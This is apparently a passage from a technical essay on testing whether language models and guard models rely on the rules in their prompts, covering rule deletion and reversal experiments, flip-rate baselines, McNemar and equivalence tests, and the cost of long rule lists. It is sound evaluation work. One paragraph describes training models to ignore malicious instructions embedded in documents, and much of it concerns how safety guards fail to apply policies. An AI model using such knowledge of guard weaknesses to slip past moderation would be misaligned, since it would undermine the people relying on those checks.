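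Test sets can contain their own shortcuts. Sadhu and colleagues trained a simple word-count classifier on part of DynaBench's test conversations, without the policies, and it separated violations from compliant conversations almost perfectly. Its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random violation higher than a random compliant conversation, was 0.982. But when they trained the classifier on DynaBench's training data, it did little better than chance on the test set. The word patterns that identified violations were therefore peculiar to the test set, and DynaGuard is unlikely to have learned them in training. This flaw in the test set doesn't directly show how DynaGuard works, but it makes a high DynaBench score weak evidence that a guard uses the rules.

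### When the policy contradicts the model's habits

A model's learned ideas of harm are easiest to detect when a policy contradicts them. In *Alignment Inertia*, Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026) first asked two open models to decide whether a platform should remove or allow a post, without giving any criteria. They then added a policy more permissive or more restrictive than the model's own decisions. This is a removal test in reverse, since it adds the policy instead of removing it.

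The models were Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, both now old. Each was tested on 500 health claims and 500 posts from a hate speech dataset. The permissive health policy removed only claims that contradict the scientific consensus, while the restrictive one also removed contested and unproven claims. For hate speech, the permissive policy removed only explicit dehumanisation, while the restrictive one removed anything offensive.

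For the permissive policy, the researchers counted how many of the posts the model had originally removed were now allowed. For the restrictive policy, they counted how many of the posts it had originally allowed were now removed. They call it alignment inertia when the decision stays the same. The restrictive health policy changed only 10.2 percent of Llama's original decisions to allow a post.

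The count includes many decisions that should have stayed the same, because the permissive hate speech policy still requires removing dehumanising posts and the restrictive health policy still allows true claims. The last two columns below count only the cases where the policy required a change. They rely on the study's key, which lists the decision each policy requires for each type of post, and on numbers of posts reconstructed from the study's percentages for each type.

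| Model | Posts | Policy | Changed, as published | Cases that required a change | Changed among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | health | permissive | 69.4% | 70 of 157 | 80% |
| Llama | health | restrictive | 10.2% | 130 of 343 | 17% |
| Llama | hate speech | permissive | 50.9% | 227 of 373 | 69% |
| Llama | hate speech | restrictive | 48.0% | 28 of 127 | 86% |
| Mistral | health | permissive | 80.0% | 194 of 310 | 90% |
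| Mistral | health | restrictive | 67.4% | 73 of 190 | 74% |
| Mistral | hate speech | permissive | 73.4% | 265 of 414 | 84% |
| Mistral | hate speech | restrictive | 58.1% | 14 of 86 | 93% |

The models followed the policies considerably more often than the published figures suggest. The exception is Llama under the restrictive health policy, which still changed only 17 percent of the decisions it should have. Ignoring the policy may be only part of the reason, because about half of those cases were false claims that Llama had allowed, and a model that can't identify a claim as false will allow it under either prompt.

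The correction also reverses one of the study's findings about fine-tuning. After Barreto and colleagues trained Llama on examples labelled under the restrictive hate speech policy, the share of changed decisions fell from 48.0 to 21.3 percent, which they describe as a substantial worsening. But the policy allowed 99 of the 127 posts, because they were neither hateful nor offensive. When given the policy, Llama wrongly removed 37 of these 99 posts before the training and only 5 afterwards. It correctly removed 24 of the other 28 posts before the training and 22 afterwards, so the training mostly made it better at following the policy.

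The tendency to keep a learned decision against an explicit rule remains after these corrections, but its strength varies. It was strongest for Llama's health decisions and for the permissive hate speech policy, where Llama kept about three in ten of the decisions it should have changed.

### Earlier evidence and newer models

Doubts about whether models use their instructions predate policy-reading guards. Webson and Pavlick reported in 2021 that language models given a few training examples could do about as well with misleading instructions as with good ones. If a model performs a task equally well when the prompt describes a different task, it must be learning the task mostly from the examples.

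Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, asked the same question about instruction tuning, which trains a model on many tasks with written definitions so that it can perform new ones. They trained versions of T5-large, a 770-million-parameter model, on 756 tasks. One version learned from the full definitions. For another, they cut the definitions of classification tasks down to the list of possible labels and removed the definitions of all other tasks. The two versions did almost equally well on 119 new tasks.

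Much of what the models learned was the answer format. On classification tasks, training on one example per task raised the share of outputs that were valid labels from 27 to 97 percent. Accuracy rose from about 13 to 43 percent, but guessing at random among the valid labels gave 42.6 percent. With 200 examples per task, accuracy reached 52 percent, so more training did teach the models something beyond the format.

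Kung and Peng, like Yin and colleagues, retrained the models on the emptied instructions, so this is not quite the error that a guard makes when it ignores a deletion. But Kung and Peng also ran a direct removal test on Alpaca, which was trained on a wide range of instructions but not on these tasks. Emptying the task definitions at test time lowered Alpaca's classification accuracy by 3.4 points and its score on tasks with written answers by 9.6 points. Alpaca made some use of the definitions, and used them more where a list of labels could not replace them.

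The strongest current models depend on written rules far more when the rules are specific and unusual. GPT-6 Astra failed almost all of the *ICLWorld* computer tasks without the written rule, so it must have been using the rule when the prompt included it. But those tasks don't involve a strong learned idea of harm, and none of the violated-rule tests described here includes a model as strong as GPT-6 Astra. Reasoning did help in the tests described here. It raised Qwen3-4B's flip rate and its consistency under reordering, and it raised Llama-3.1-8B's success on the account rules.

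Small, fast guards can fail on a simple edit. *Jev-Guard* (2026) describes a request to keep public analytics data for 90 days under a policy that allowed up to 90. The tester changed the limit to 30, which made the request a violation. The model's safety output correctly changed from "safe" to "unsafe", but a separate output, which chooses between "compliant" and "violation", still gave "compliant". A developer who checked only the safety output would have concluded that the model had applied the new limit.

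### Training a guard to follow the list

The most direct remedy is to put the removal test into the training data. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) did this in *Llama Guard*, for a guard that Meta built on a 7-billion-parameter model. Its prompt lists categories of unsafe content, such as weapons or criminal planning. In some training examples, the researchers deleted every category that the message violated and changed the correct verdict to "safe". In others, they deleted categories that the message did not violate and kept the verdict. They also shuffled the category numbers so that the guard could not memorise them.

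Only the relabelled examples penalise a guard for ignoring the list. If a trainer deletes only unviolated categories, the verdict never changes, so a guard that ignores the list can still get every safe-or-unsafe verdict right. When the trainer also deletes violated categories, the same message is unsafe in one example and safe in another, and the guard needs the list to determine which verdict is correct. *Llama Guard 3 Vision* (2024), which presents a later Meta guard for conversations about images, describes deleting unviolated categories so that the model learns to consider only the listed ones, but does not mention relabelled examples in that description.

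Inan and colleagues' results give an indirect test of the method. They put one category at a time in the prompt and counted messages that violated only other categories as safe. A guard that flagged all harmful messages would do badly on this test. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. For users' messages, Llama Guard scored 0.927 on criminal planning and 0.944 on drugs, but 0.798 on weapons and 0.692 on sexual content. With all the categories in the prompt, it scored 0.945. The guard was clearly sensitive to which category was listed, though less so for some categories. The lower scores may partly reflect the rarity of those categories, since only 166 of the 13,997 prompts concerned weapons. Measuring how much the relabelled examples contributed would require a second guard trained without them.

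LPG instead requires the guard to name the rules that a conversation violates, which Li and colleagues hope will tie each verdict to a specific rule. They also gave almost every training example a new list of rules in random order. But the list for an unsafe example always included the violated rule, so training did not teach LPG that the same conversation becomes safe when that rule is missing. This may be why LPG-4B could identify the right rule so well and still keep most of its verdicts after that rule was removed.

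Li and colleagues report better results for LPG-4B on rule order than on rule deletion. They modified DynaBench by shuffling the rules in half of the examples and deleting the violated rules from 30 percent of the unsafe ones, changing the correct verdict for the latter to "safe". LPG-4B's accuracy fell only from 73.90 to 72.19 percent, while that of DynaGuard-4B, a smaller version of DynaGuard, fell from 71.82 to 59.48. But DynaGuard-8B scored 71.82 on the modified set, two conversations out of 543 behind LPG-4B.

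Guards that rarely flag anything also score higher on the modified set. About 80 of its 267 violations should have become safe, so a guard that labeled every conversation safe would score about 66 percent, up from 51 percent on the original. Qwen3-4B, which missed most violations, rose from 56.90 to 63.05 percent. A separate score for the conversations with deleted rules would have avoided this problem.

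Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) extended relabelling beyond deletion in *CoPE*, where they trained a 9-billion-parameter model on posts that carry opposite labels under different policies. For each type of harm, they wrote policies ranging from very permissive to very strict. For some types, they also dropped a single definition or protected group from a policy and relabelled the same posts. They kept only policies clear enough for separate readings to agree, because a vague policy would let the model fall back on its own sense of what is offensive.

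The model's F1 score for hate speech was 91 percent on posts and policies held out from training, against 87 for GPT-4o and 73 for Llama-3.1-8B. For harassment it was 73 percent, against 30 for GPT-4o. The held-out policies were variations on the same types as the training policies. The two lead researchers work for the company that makes the model. The researchers did not report how often deleting the violated rule changed the verdict, so the scores show better overall agreement with written policies but don't show whether the model relied on each rule.

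Feng and colleagues apply the same principle to records of what AI agents do. In their training data, they change either the policy (a permission, condition, limit or exception) or the agent's actions while keeping the other fixed. They also include reordered and renumbered rules. Their 4-billion-parameter guard reached 89.30 percent accuracy on their own test set, compared with 64.10 percent for DynaGuard-8B. On DynaBench, their guard scored 71.82 percent and DynaGuard-8B scored 80.11 percent. Each guard did better on the test set its own developers had built, so this training may teach a guard to follow changes in the kinds of policy it has seen, but not to follow any policy it is given.

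## How to run and read a removal test

Deleting one rule and comparing the answers cannot show whether something else made the rule unnecessary or the model ignored it. A tester learns more by running the same inputs under several versions of the prompt:

- the full prompt a second time, unchanged
- the prompt without an inapplicable rule of similar length
- the prompt without the applicable rule
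- the prompt without the applicable rule and every rule that overlaps with it
- the prompt without any rules
- the prompt with the opposite rule in place of the applicable one

Suppose a shop uses a model to label customers' messages "urgent" or "routine", with a prompt that contains 24 rules. One rule is that messages reporting damage on arrival are urgent. Two others overlap with it: messages about faulty products are urgent, and so are requests for a replacement. The tester collects 200 messages that report damage on arrival.

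Before running the test, the tester decides which label would be correct under each version of the prompt. With the damage rule, "urgent" is correct for all 200 messages, and with the opposite rule, "routine" is correct. With all three rules removed, the prompt doesn't specify which label to use, so neither is a mistake.

The first run labels 184 messages urgent and 16 routine. The table compares every other run with it.

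| Change to the prompt | Urgent to routine | Routine to urgent | Flip rate | Total urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (second run) | 3 | 3 | 3.0% | 184 |
| Delete an inapplicable rule | 4 | 3 | 3.5% | 183 |
| Delete the damage rule | 8 | 3 | 5.5% | 179 |
| Delete the damage rule and both overlapping rules | 61 | 2 | 31.5% | 125 |
| Delete all 24 rules | 70 | 2 | 36.0% | 116 |
| Delete both overlapping rules and reverse the damage rule | 168 | 1 | 84.5% | 17 |

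### Random variation and the effect of any edit

In the example, six labels changed when the tester ran an identical prompt again. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words, and testers often set it to zero to try to prevent such changes. This reduces the variation but doesn't remove it. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) attributes the remaining variation to details of the computation, such as rounding and how a server groups requests. These can shift the probabilities slightly, which is enough to change the answer when two answers are almost tied. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the flip rate between repeated runs of GPT-4o-mini fell from 13.3 percent at a temperature of one to 2.8 percent at zero. For GPT-4.1-mini, it fell only from 13.9 to 7.9 percent.

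Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, show how much this matters. They tested models that read a record of an AI agent's actions, together with a written policy, and judge whether the agent behaved safely. They ran each unchanged prompt three times at temperature zero and subtracted the disagreement between those runs from the flip rate after an edit:

excess flip rate = flip rate after the edit − flip rate between identical runs.

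When the same prompt was run repeatedly, GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts disagreed 6.8 percent of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5's disagreed 0.7 percent. Rewording the policy without changing its meaning flipped about 7.9 percent of GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts and 4.3 percent of Claude Haiku's. GPT-5.4-mini looks less stable on flip rate alone, but its rate was only 1.1 points higher than for identical runs, which could be chance, while Claude Haiku's was 3.6 points higher.

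The baseline has to use the same comparison as the test. Suppose a model labels a message urgent 80 percent of the time. Two single runs disagree 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32 percent of the time, but a single run disagrees with the majority answer from three other runs only about 26 percent of the time. A tester who compares each new answer with a majority, but measures random variation between single runs, will subtract too large a baseline from the test result.

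Deleting an inapplicable rule controls for the side effects of editing. Any deletion shortens the prompt and moves the text below it, and either change can affect the model's answer. When Weng and colleagues moved a policy's exceptions to a separate section at the front, without changing what they covered, the excess flip rate was 6.4 to 9.1 points for three of their four main models. Adding irrelevant details such as version numbers flipped 2.5 to 10.5 percent of verdicts, before any subtraction. A more capable model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had no excess flips when the researchers reworded or rearranged the policy, so this problem may be shrinking.

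The control should match the size of the edit. A tester who deletes three overlapping rules should compare the result with deleting three inapplicable ones, and one who deletes the whole list should also try a list of irrelevant rules. Added instructions need a matching control too. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) compares a reminder meant to prevent a reasoning error with an unrelated reminder of about the same length. Both changed the model's internal activity, but only the reminder meant to prevent the error substantially increased the activity linked to analytical reasoning.

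### Deleting one rule, its neighbours and the whole list

In the invented example, deleting the damage rule changed 5.5 percent of the labels, barely more than the 3.5 percent changed by deleting an inapplicable rule. Deleting the two overlapping rules as well raised this to 31.5 percent, so those rules had hidden most of the damage rule's contribution. Deleting the other 21 rules too changed only a few more labels.

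With no rules in the prompt, the model still marked 114 of the 184 messages urgent, either by default or because of something else in the prompt, such as a task description that defines "urgent" as anything needing a quick reply.

Deleting one rule can also lower accuracy more than deleting the rule and the instructions around it. Hu, Sandhu and Wasif (2026), in *PROMPT*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 images of eye charts with 61 letter Es and asked which way each E pointed. The full prompt contained a rule for working out the direction, a block that restricted how the model could reason before answering, and instructions on the output format. The model got 98.6 percent of the letters right with the full prompt, 50.1 percent with only the rule removed, and 74.8 percent with a bare prompt that had neither the rule nor the surrounding instructions.

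The loss from removing the rule was 48.5 points when the surrounding instructions stayed and 23.8 points when they were removed too. Hu and colleagues suggest that these instructions suppressed the rough guesswork that a bare prompt allows. Without the rule, 63 percent of the model's wrong answers were the word "right", the direction an ordinary E faces. A tester who removed only the rule would overestimate how much worse the model does with a bare prompt.

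In the same study, removing the block that restricted reasoning while keeping the rule changed accuracy by at most 2.3 points on any chart. The researchers had assumed that the block made the model safer.

### Replacing the rule with its opposite

With the opposite rule, the model in the invented example labelled only 17 messages urgent. It changed 168 of its original urgent labels, compared with 70 when there were no rules. So at least 98 of the changes were to messages that the model labels urgent by default. For those messages, the deletions alone could not show whether the model took the rule into account or ignored it. The result with the opposite rule shows that the model can follow a rule about damage even when the rule contradicts its default.

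The tester also has to remove the overlapping rules, or the prompt will contradict itself. A message about a cup that arrived broken would be routine under the reversed damage rule and urgent under the rule on faulty products. If the label stayed urgent, the model might have given priority to the rule on faulty products.

Weng and colleagues ran a milder version of this test by replacing a strict policy with a lenient one that covered the same risks. Between 32 and 71 percent of verdicts changed, depending on the model. Of the 516 changes across five models, 515 were from "unsafe" to "safe", which is the expected direction, and the split is far too lopsided to be chance. This shows that the models responded to how strict the policy was, but not that they changed the right verdicts, because a model that became more lenient about everything would produce the same pattern.

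A replacement changes the wording as well as the meaning, so it needs its own control, in which the rule is reworded but keeps its original meaning. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) gives an example in which a model sorts research questions into categories. Kappa measures agreement, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. On one of the two judgements the model made, identical runs had a kappa of 0.91 or 0.95. When the researchers rewrote the prompt without changing its meaning, kappa fell to 0.68. When they kept the definitions word for word but replaced the category names with codes such as L1, it fell to 0.57, which suggests that the model relied partly on the meanings of the names and not only on the definitions.

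A failed reversal is hard to interpret for the same reason. If the tester reverses a sentiment rule so that praise counts as "negative", the rule conflicts with the word's ordinary meaning. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), which tested worked examples with swapped labels, concludes that small models cannot learn such a reversal. A model that used the original rule may therefore keep its old answer because it cannot follow the reversed one.

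### Four ways to take away an instruction's force

A tester can also replace an instruction with text that requires nothing. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Identify, Classify, Act*, did this while building training data. They wanted to train models to follow useful instructions inside documents, such as a note in an email thread asking for an attachment, while ignoring malicious ones. An example was useful for this only if the embedded instruction affected the output, so they produced four variants of each document:

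- **Deletion:** the instruction is gone.
- **Background:** a sentence in its place describes itself as background and not a requirement.
- **Optional:** a sentence describes itself as a suggestion that the reader may consider.
- **Non-binding neighbour:** a sentence describes itself as related context that does not define the workflow or the output.

GPT-5.4 wrote an output for each variant, then compared these with the original and scored the instruction's necessity from 1 to 5, where 5 meant that removing or weakening it clearly changed the output. Of the candidates, 71.6 percent scored 5 and 15.3 percent scored 4. The remaining 13.1 percent scored 3 or lower, although the researchers had written their instructions to be relevant.

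A 4-billion-parameter model rejected 91.2 percent of malicious instructions after training on 3,600 examples that scored 5, and 77.3 percent after training on the same number of unfiltered examples. This supports using the score as a filter, but the check has several weaknesses as a removal test. GPT-5.4 ran at a temperature of one, and the published procedure doesn't include a second run of the unchanged document, so some differences could be random. It also wrote all four outputs in response to a single prompt that showed the variants side by side. And a single score for all four variants hides any difference between them.

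The three replacement sentences are also fixed, so none of them mentions what the original instruction asked for. If the instruction was "Attach the revised diagram," no variant mentions a diagram. All four variants therefore delete the instruction's content, and three put filler in its place. To test whether it matters that an instruction is compulsory, the tester would have to keep its content and weaken only its force, as in "You could attach the revised diagram if it seems useful." If the model still attached the diagram, it would be responding to the information rather than the command.

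Deletion and replacement can give different results. After a deletion, the model can fall back on its defaults or on other rules, which may produce the same answer. An opposite rule requires a different answer, so the answer can change even though deleting the original had no effect, as in the invented example. The reverse also happens. A replacement keeps the topic in the prompt, so a model that reacts only to the topic may change its answer after a deletion but not after a replacement. LPG-4B's verdicts on the account rules fit this pattern, although the difficulty of those rules was part of the reason. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026), which studies the parts of a security filter, also treats the two as separate tests and notes that a substitution can leave a benchmark score almost unchanged because it affects few of the test inputs.

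### Testing whether a difference is real

Two runs of the same prompt should produce about as many flips in one direction as in the other. A clear imbalance therefore suggests that the edit had an effect. McNemar's test, the standard test for this kind of paired comparison, measures how surprising the imbalance is. Let b be the number of flips from urgent to routine and c the number from routine to urgent. If the edit had no effect, each flip would be like a coin toss, and the probability of a result at least this lopsided would be

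p = 2 × Σ C(b + c, k) / 2^(b + c),

where k runs from 0 to the smaller of b and c, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. (If b and c are equal, p is 1.) When the tester deleted the damage rule, b was 8 and c was 3, so

p = 2 × (1 + 11 + 55 + 165) / 2,048 = 0.23.

Chance would produce an imbalance this large almost a quarter of the time. For the joint deletion, with 61 flips one way and 2 the other, p is less than one in a trillion. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) follows the common convention of using this exact formula when there are fewer than 25 flips and an approximation when there are more.

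The test uses only the inputs whose answers changed. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 problems, in which one method corrects eight of another's mistakes and makes one new mistake. The test leaves out the 11 problems on which the methods agree and yields a p-value of 0.04.

Pairing the answers makes a test more sensitive because it removes differences in difficulty between inputs. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared 40 pairs of models and found that a formula for unpaired data typically required 2.15 times as many test items as McNemar's test. In Hu and colleagues' second experiment, removing the rule for finding the direction lowered accuracy by 14.1 points on 64 mammogram images. Their planned analysis, which ignored the pairing, gave a 95 percent confidence interval from −3.1 to 29.7 points.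 A later analysis that accounted for differences between images gave an interval from 3.5 to 24.6 points, which excludes zero.

McNemar's test, however, detects only an imbalance between flips in the two directions. If an edit flips 30 answers one way and 30 the other, p is 1, although 60 answers have changed. The tester should also compare the total number of flips with the number between identical runs. The test also assumes that the inputs are independent, which is doubtful when 200 sentences come from ten templates. A tester who checks 24 rules that have no effect, each at the usual threshold of p < 0.05, should expect about one false positive.

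#### When there is no significant change

A p-value of 0.23 does not show that deleting the damage rule had no effect. To support that conclusion, the tester has to decide in advance how small a change would be negligible, and then show that the true change is probably smaller. This is called equivalence testing. An approximate 90 percent confidence interval for the change, with N inputs, is

(b − c)/N ± 1.645 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/N) / N.

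For the damage rule, the interval is 2.5 ± 2.7 points, or −0.2 to 5.2. If the shop regards changes of up to 10 points as negligible, the tester can call the two prompts equivalent, because the whole interval lies within that limit. With a limit of 5 points, the tester can't, because the interval extends to 5.2.

The choice of limit can decide the result. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026), a study of AI maths tutors, applied an equivalence test to 15 pairs of conditions, with 530 dialogues in each condition. All 15 pairs were equivalent with a limit of 10 points, but only three were with a limit of 5 points.

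If none of 200 independent answers changes, the true flip rate could still be as high as about 1.5 percent, because that rate would produce no flips in 200 inputs about 5 percent of the time.

### When the label stays but its probability falls

Deleting a rule can leave the label unchanged but make it much less probable. Suppose that, for one of the invented messages, deleting the damage rule lowers the probability of "urgent" from 0.96 to 0.83. The label is still "urgent", so the drop doesn't affect the flip rate. But the evidence for "urgent", measured in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), has halved from 3.2 to 1.6. If deleting the inapplicable rule leaves the probability at 0.95, the damage rule was contributing to the label, and another small change to the prompt might flip it.

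Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, show how far probabilities and labels can diverge. They compared ten minimal prompts, which gave no instructions, with ten prompts that described the task and listed the labels. They read the model's answer both by taking the label with the highest probability as the next word and by letting the model write freely and looking for a label in the text.

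These are the average results for Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from 2024, on film-review sentiment. This version was not trained to follow instructions.

| Measure | Minimal prompts | Prompts with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the next word is either label | 0.8% | 39.2% |
| Accuracy, taking the more probable label | 82.6% | 77.6% |
| Accuracy, reading the text the model writes | 1.2% | 64.3% |

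Without instructions, the probability that the model produced either label fell by a factor of almost 50, yet the more probable label was correct slightly more often. A tester who compared only the two labels would conclude that the instructions were useless, but the output shows that the model hardly ever gave a usable answer without them. The five-point gap in accuracy is small compared with the variation between prompts, so it doesn't show that instructions made the model worse at judging sentiment.

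A tester should therefore track the total probability of the permitted labels, to see whether the model is answering in the required form, and each label's share of that total, to see which answer it favours. Pecher and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity. These did well with either kind of prompt, which suggests that the missing instructions mainly affected how the models expressed the answer, not whether they could work it out.

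That experiment removed the whole task description rather than a single rule, and used models of at most 13 billion parameters. Probabilities are also less useful for models that reason in writing before they answer. By the time such a model reaches the label, its reasoning has usually determined it, so the label's probability may be close to 1 regardless of how much the rule contributed. For these models, or when a company does not disclose probabilities, the tester can run each prompt many times and count how often each answer appears.

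### How 95 percent agreement can hide a large effect

When one answer is much more common than the other, an edit can have a large effect and still leave nearly all the answers unchanged. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) provide an example in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* Their benchmark, ModerationBench, contains 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky that team members labelled by hand. One quarter of the benchmark is a random sample of all Bluesky posts, and only 2.7 percent of the posts in that sample were unsafe.

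The researchers gave models four versions of Bluesky's policy. The shortest had only a definition of each label. The others added the reasons behind the policy, detailed rules, or both. Gemma 4 gave the same verdict under all four versions on 95 percent of the random posts, and Qwen3.5 on 96 percent. Yet the detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged and raised the F1 score by up to 25 percent.

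Some rough arithmetic shows how both can be true. About 27 of the 1,000 random posts were unsafe. With the full policy, Gemma 4 caught 67 percent of these, or 18, and 42 percent of its flags were correct, so it flagged about 43 posts. Suppose it had flagged twice as many, 86, with only the definitions, and that these included 23 of the unsafe posts and all 43 that it flagged later. The F1 score is twice the number of correct flags, divided by the number of flagged posts plus the number of unsafe posts:

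definitions only: 2 × 23 / (86 + 27) = 0.41
full policy: 2 × 18 / (43 + 27) = 0.51

The score rises by about a quarter although only 4.3 percent of verdicts (43) changed. Almost all the others are for harmless posts that neither version would flag.

Calculating the flip rate separately for each starting answer solves this problem. In this reconstruction, half of the 86 flagged posts lose their flag, while none of the 914 unflagged posts gains one. Kappa also helps because it corrects for the agreement two runs would reach by chance when both rarely flag anything. Here kappa is only about 0.65, although the raw agreement is 95.7 percent.

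#### Rules that no model cited

The team also asked Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 to quote the parts of the policy that supported their decisions on 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already moderated. The full policy had 177 rules. Gemma 4 never cited 50.3 percent of them, Qwen3.5 never cited 47.5 percent, and neither model ever cited 71 of the rules, or 40.1 percent.

The 71 rules may still have had an effect. Some concern spam, impersonation or copyright, while the researchers chose the posts from nine other categories, such as nudity and threats. The models also supplied the quotations after making their decisions, and citations were weak evidence of reliance in Luz de Araujo and Roth's experiment too. The models cited few of the passages explaining the reasons for the policy, yet adding those passages reduced flagging on random posts for most models. A direct test would delete all 71 rules at once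 and count how many decisions change, preferably on posts to which some of the rules apply.

#### Replacing a guard's whole policy

Majumdar and colleagues also tested Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter guard model that Meta trained on a fixed list of harms. They ran it with that list and then with Bluesky's policy instead, which amounts to replacing the whole specification set. Its F1 score on random posts rose from 0.14 to 0.24. Meta derived Llama Guard 4 from Llama 4 Scout, a general-purpose model that scored 0.44 with Bluesky's policy.

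The guard did respond to the new policy. It flagged fewer random posts (7.5 percent, down from 11.5) and more of the posts Bluesky had moderated (54.9 percent, up from 47.6). Llama 4 Scout flagged 91.7 percent of the moderated posts, so the guard still missed many violations. The researchers conclude that safety training on a fixed list makes a model hard to steer. The guard is also much smaller than Llama 4 Scout, which may explain part of the gap.

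### From results to explanations

The table below applies to rules whose deletion leaves the correct answer either unchanged or undetermined. "Changed" means more answers changed than in the matching control, and "followed" means most answers obeyed the opposite rule.

| Applicable rule deleted | Overlapping rules deleted too | All rules deleted | Opposite rule | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
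| changed | changed | changed | followed | The answers rely on the applicable rule. |
| same | changed | changed | followed | Overlapping rules made it redundant. |
| same | same | same | followed | The model's defaults or the rest of the prompt already produce the answer. |
| changed | either | same | followed | Other rules mislead the model when the applicable one is missing. |
| same | same | changed | followed | Ambiguous: the tester missed an overlapping rule, or the model reacts to having a list at all. |
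| same | changed | changed | not followed | Ambiguous: the model reacts to the topic of the rules and not their content, or cannot apply the opposite rule. |
| same | same | same | not followed | Ambiguous: the model ignores the rule, cannot apply its opposite, or has a default too strong for either to change. |

Further runs can resolve some of the ambiguous cases. If answers change only when the whole list is removed, the tester can substitute a list of irrelevant rules. If the original answers return, having a list was enough to produce them. If they don't, deleting half of the original list's remaining rules at a time may reveal the one that matters. If the model does not follow the opposite rule, the tester can let it reason before answering, or ask it to apply the same condition with meaningless labels. If it then succeeds, it can apply the condition, and a strong default is the more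 likely explanation for the earlier failure.

The readings are different when deleting the rule changes the correct answer, as when the violated rule is deleted from a guard model's policy. "Same" in the first column then means the model is making mistakes, unless another rule still covers the case. DynaGuard-8B's verdicts mostly changed only when the whole policy was missing, which resembles the first of the ambiguous rows.

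Different inputs in the same test can belong to different rows, so the tester should also compare each input's answers across all the runs. In the invented example, at least 53 messages kept their label when the damage rule was missing but changed it when the overlapping rules were missing too, which suggests redundancy. At least 98 stayed urgent without any rules but became routine under the opposite rule, which suggests a default. A few of these changes will be random, so the tester needs several runs of each prompt to classify any single message reliably.

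## Whether to delete instructions that seem to make no difference

When a removal test shows that the model answers the same way without a rule, the developer still has to decide whether to remove it permanently. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) cites a study of 1,867 software projects in which the instruction files for AI coding agents grew by an average of 226 percent over their lifetimes, and developers were less likely to delete older instructions. This caution is understandable, because a rule added after a mistake seems to be what prevents the mistake from happening again.

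### What a long list costs

The main argument for deletion is that adding rules makes a model less likely to follow the others. Yang and colleagues tested this by putting 1, 5, 10 or 19 of a task's 20 requirements in the prompt. When the prompt contained only one requirement, the models met it 98.7 percent of the time on average. With 19 in the prompt, average compliance with the stated requirements was 85.0 percent for GPT-4o and 79.7 percent for Llama-3.3-70B, so a typical GPT-4o answer missed about three. Some of the requirements conflicted, but compliance also fell for others that had no obvious conflict. For example, GPT-4o's compliance with a request for analogies and examples fell by 81.3 percentage points.

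These figures give a rough estimate of when deleting a requirement helps overall. Going from 1 requirement to 19 lowered GPT-4o's compliance by 13.7 points, or about 0.76 points for each of the 18 additions. If the decline is roughly even, deleting one of the 19 raises compliance with each of the other 18 by about 0.76 points, for a total gain of 13.7. The deletion therefore helps overall only if compliance with the deleted requirement falls by less than 13.7 points. For Llama-3.3-70B, the limit is 19 points. In the main experiment, omitting a requirement lowered compliance with it by 22.6 points on average, so deleting one at random would do more harm than good, but deleting one that the model meets by default would help. The estimate treats all requirements as equally important and uses the average of 98.7 percent for both models.

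Newer models also have difficulty with longer lists. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked five models to write a short essay under 10 to 160 rules, such as words to include or avoid, and used a program to check every rule. Claude Sonnet 5 followed all the rules in 93.8 percent of essays with 10 rules, 75.0 percent with 20, 23.8 percent with 40 and none with 80. An essay fails if it breaks even one rule, so these percentages fall faster than the rate at which the model follows each rule. If mistakes were independent, the first three percentages would correspond to following each rule 99.4, 98.6 and 96.5 percent of the time.

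The limit is lower when the rules are harder. Vasileva (2026) used rules such as avoiding a certain letter or writing an exact number of paragraphs in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*. GPT-5.5, the best of the 15 models, satisfied all the rules less than half the time once there were seven. Across the models, each added rule cut the average pass rate for a single rule by about 8 percent of its previous value.

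In both experiments, every rule applied to every answer. Many prompts consist mostly of conditional rules, only a few of which matter for a given input. *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (Kutomanov, 2026) tested a case closer to this. Models copied a text of random words while replacing certain words with others, so each rule applied only where its word occurred. Seven smaller models could handle between 10 and 36 such rules before their success rate fell to 50 percent. A month earlier, *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) had estimated that GPT-4o mini, one of the seven, could handle 37 or 38 rules at a success rate of 95 percent, so the estimate depends heavily on the method. *RuleWeaver* (2026) hid five relevant rules among 200. In one setting, Claude Opus 4.6 found the largest share of them, 62.5 percent.

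In Kutomanov's task, GPT-4o mini also often applied a rule to words it did not cover. Dipankar Sarkar reanalysed the answers that had kept their line structure. Of those with a wrongly changed word, 66 percent still had every required replacement correct. A developer who checks only the words a rule covers would count these answers as correct.

But length alone may do little harm. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) put a simple rule in a file of 25 to 500 lines, telling the coding agent Claude Code to begin every new or changed function with a particular comment. Over 1,650 sessions, the file's length had no detectable effect on compliance. The study had only a 70 percent chance of detecting a 10-point effect, although a Bayesian analysis favoured no effect by at least ten to one. An extra line about something else probably does less harm than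 an extra demand on the same answer. The rule was also needed, because the comment appeared in none of the 1,669 functions the agents wrote without the file.

### Letting a search choose the rules

Yang and colleagues built an optimiser that decides which requirements to put in the prompt. It treats each requirement as a switch, with r_i = 1 if the prompt states requirement i and 0 if it doesn't, and looks for

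r* = argmax f(r), where r = (r₁, …, r_n).

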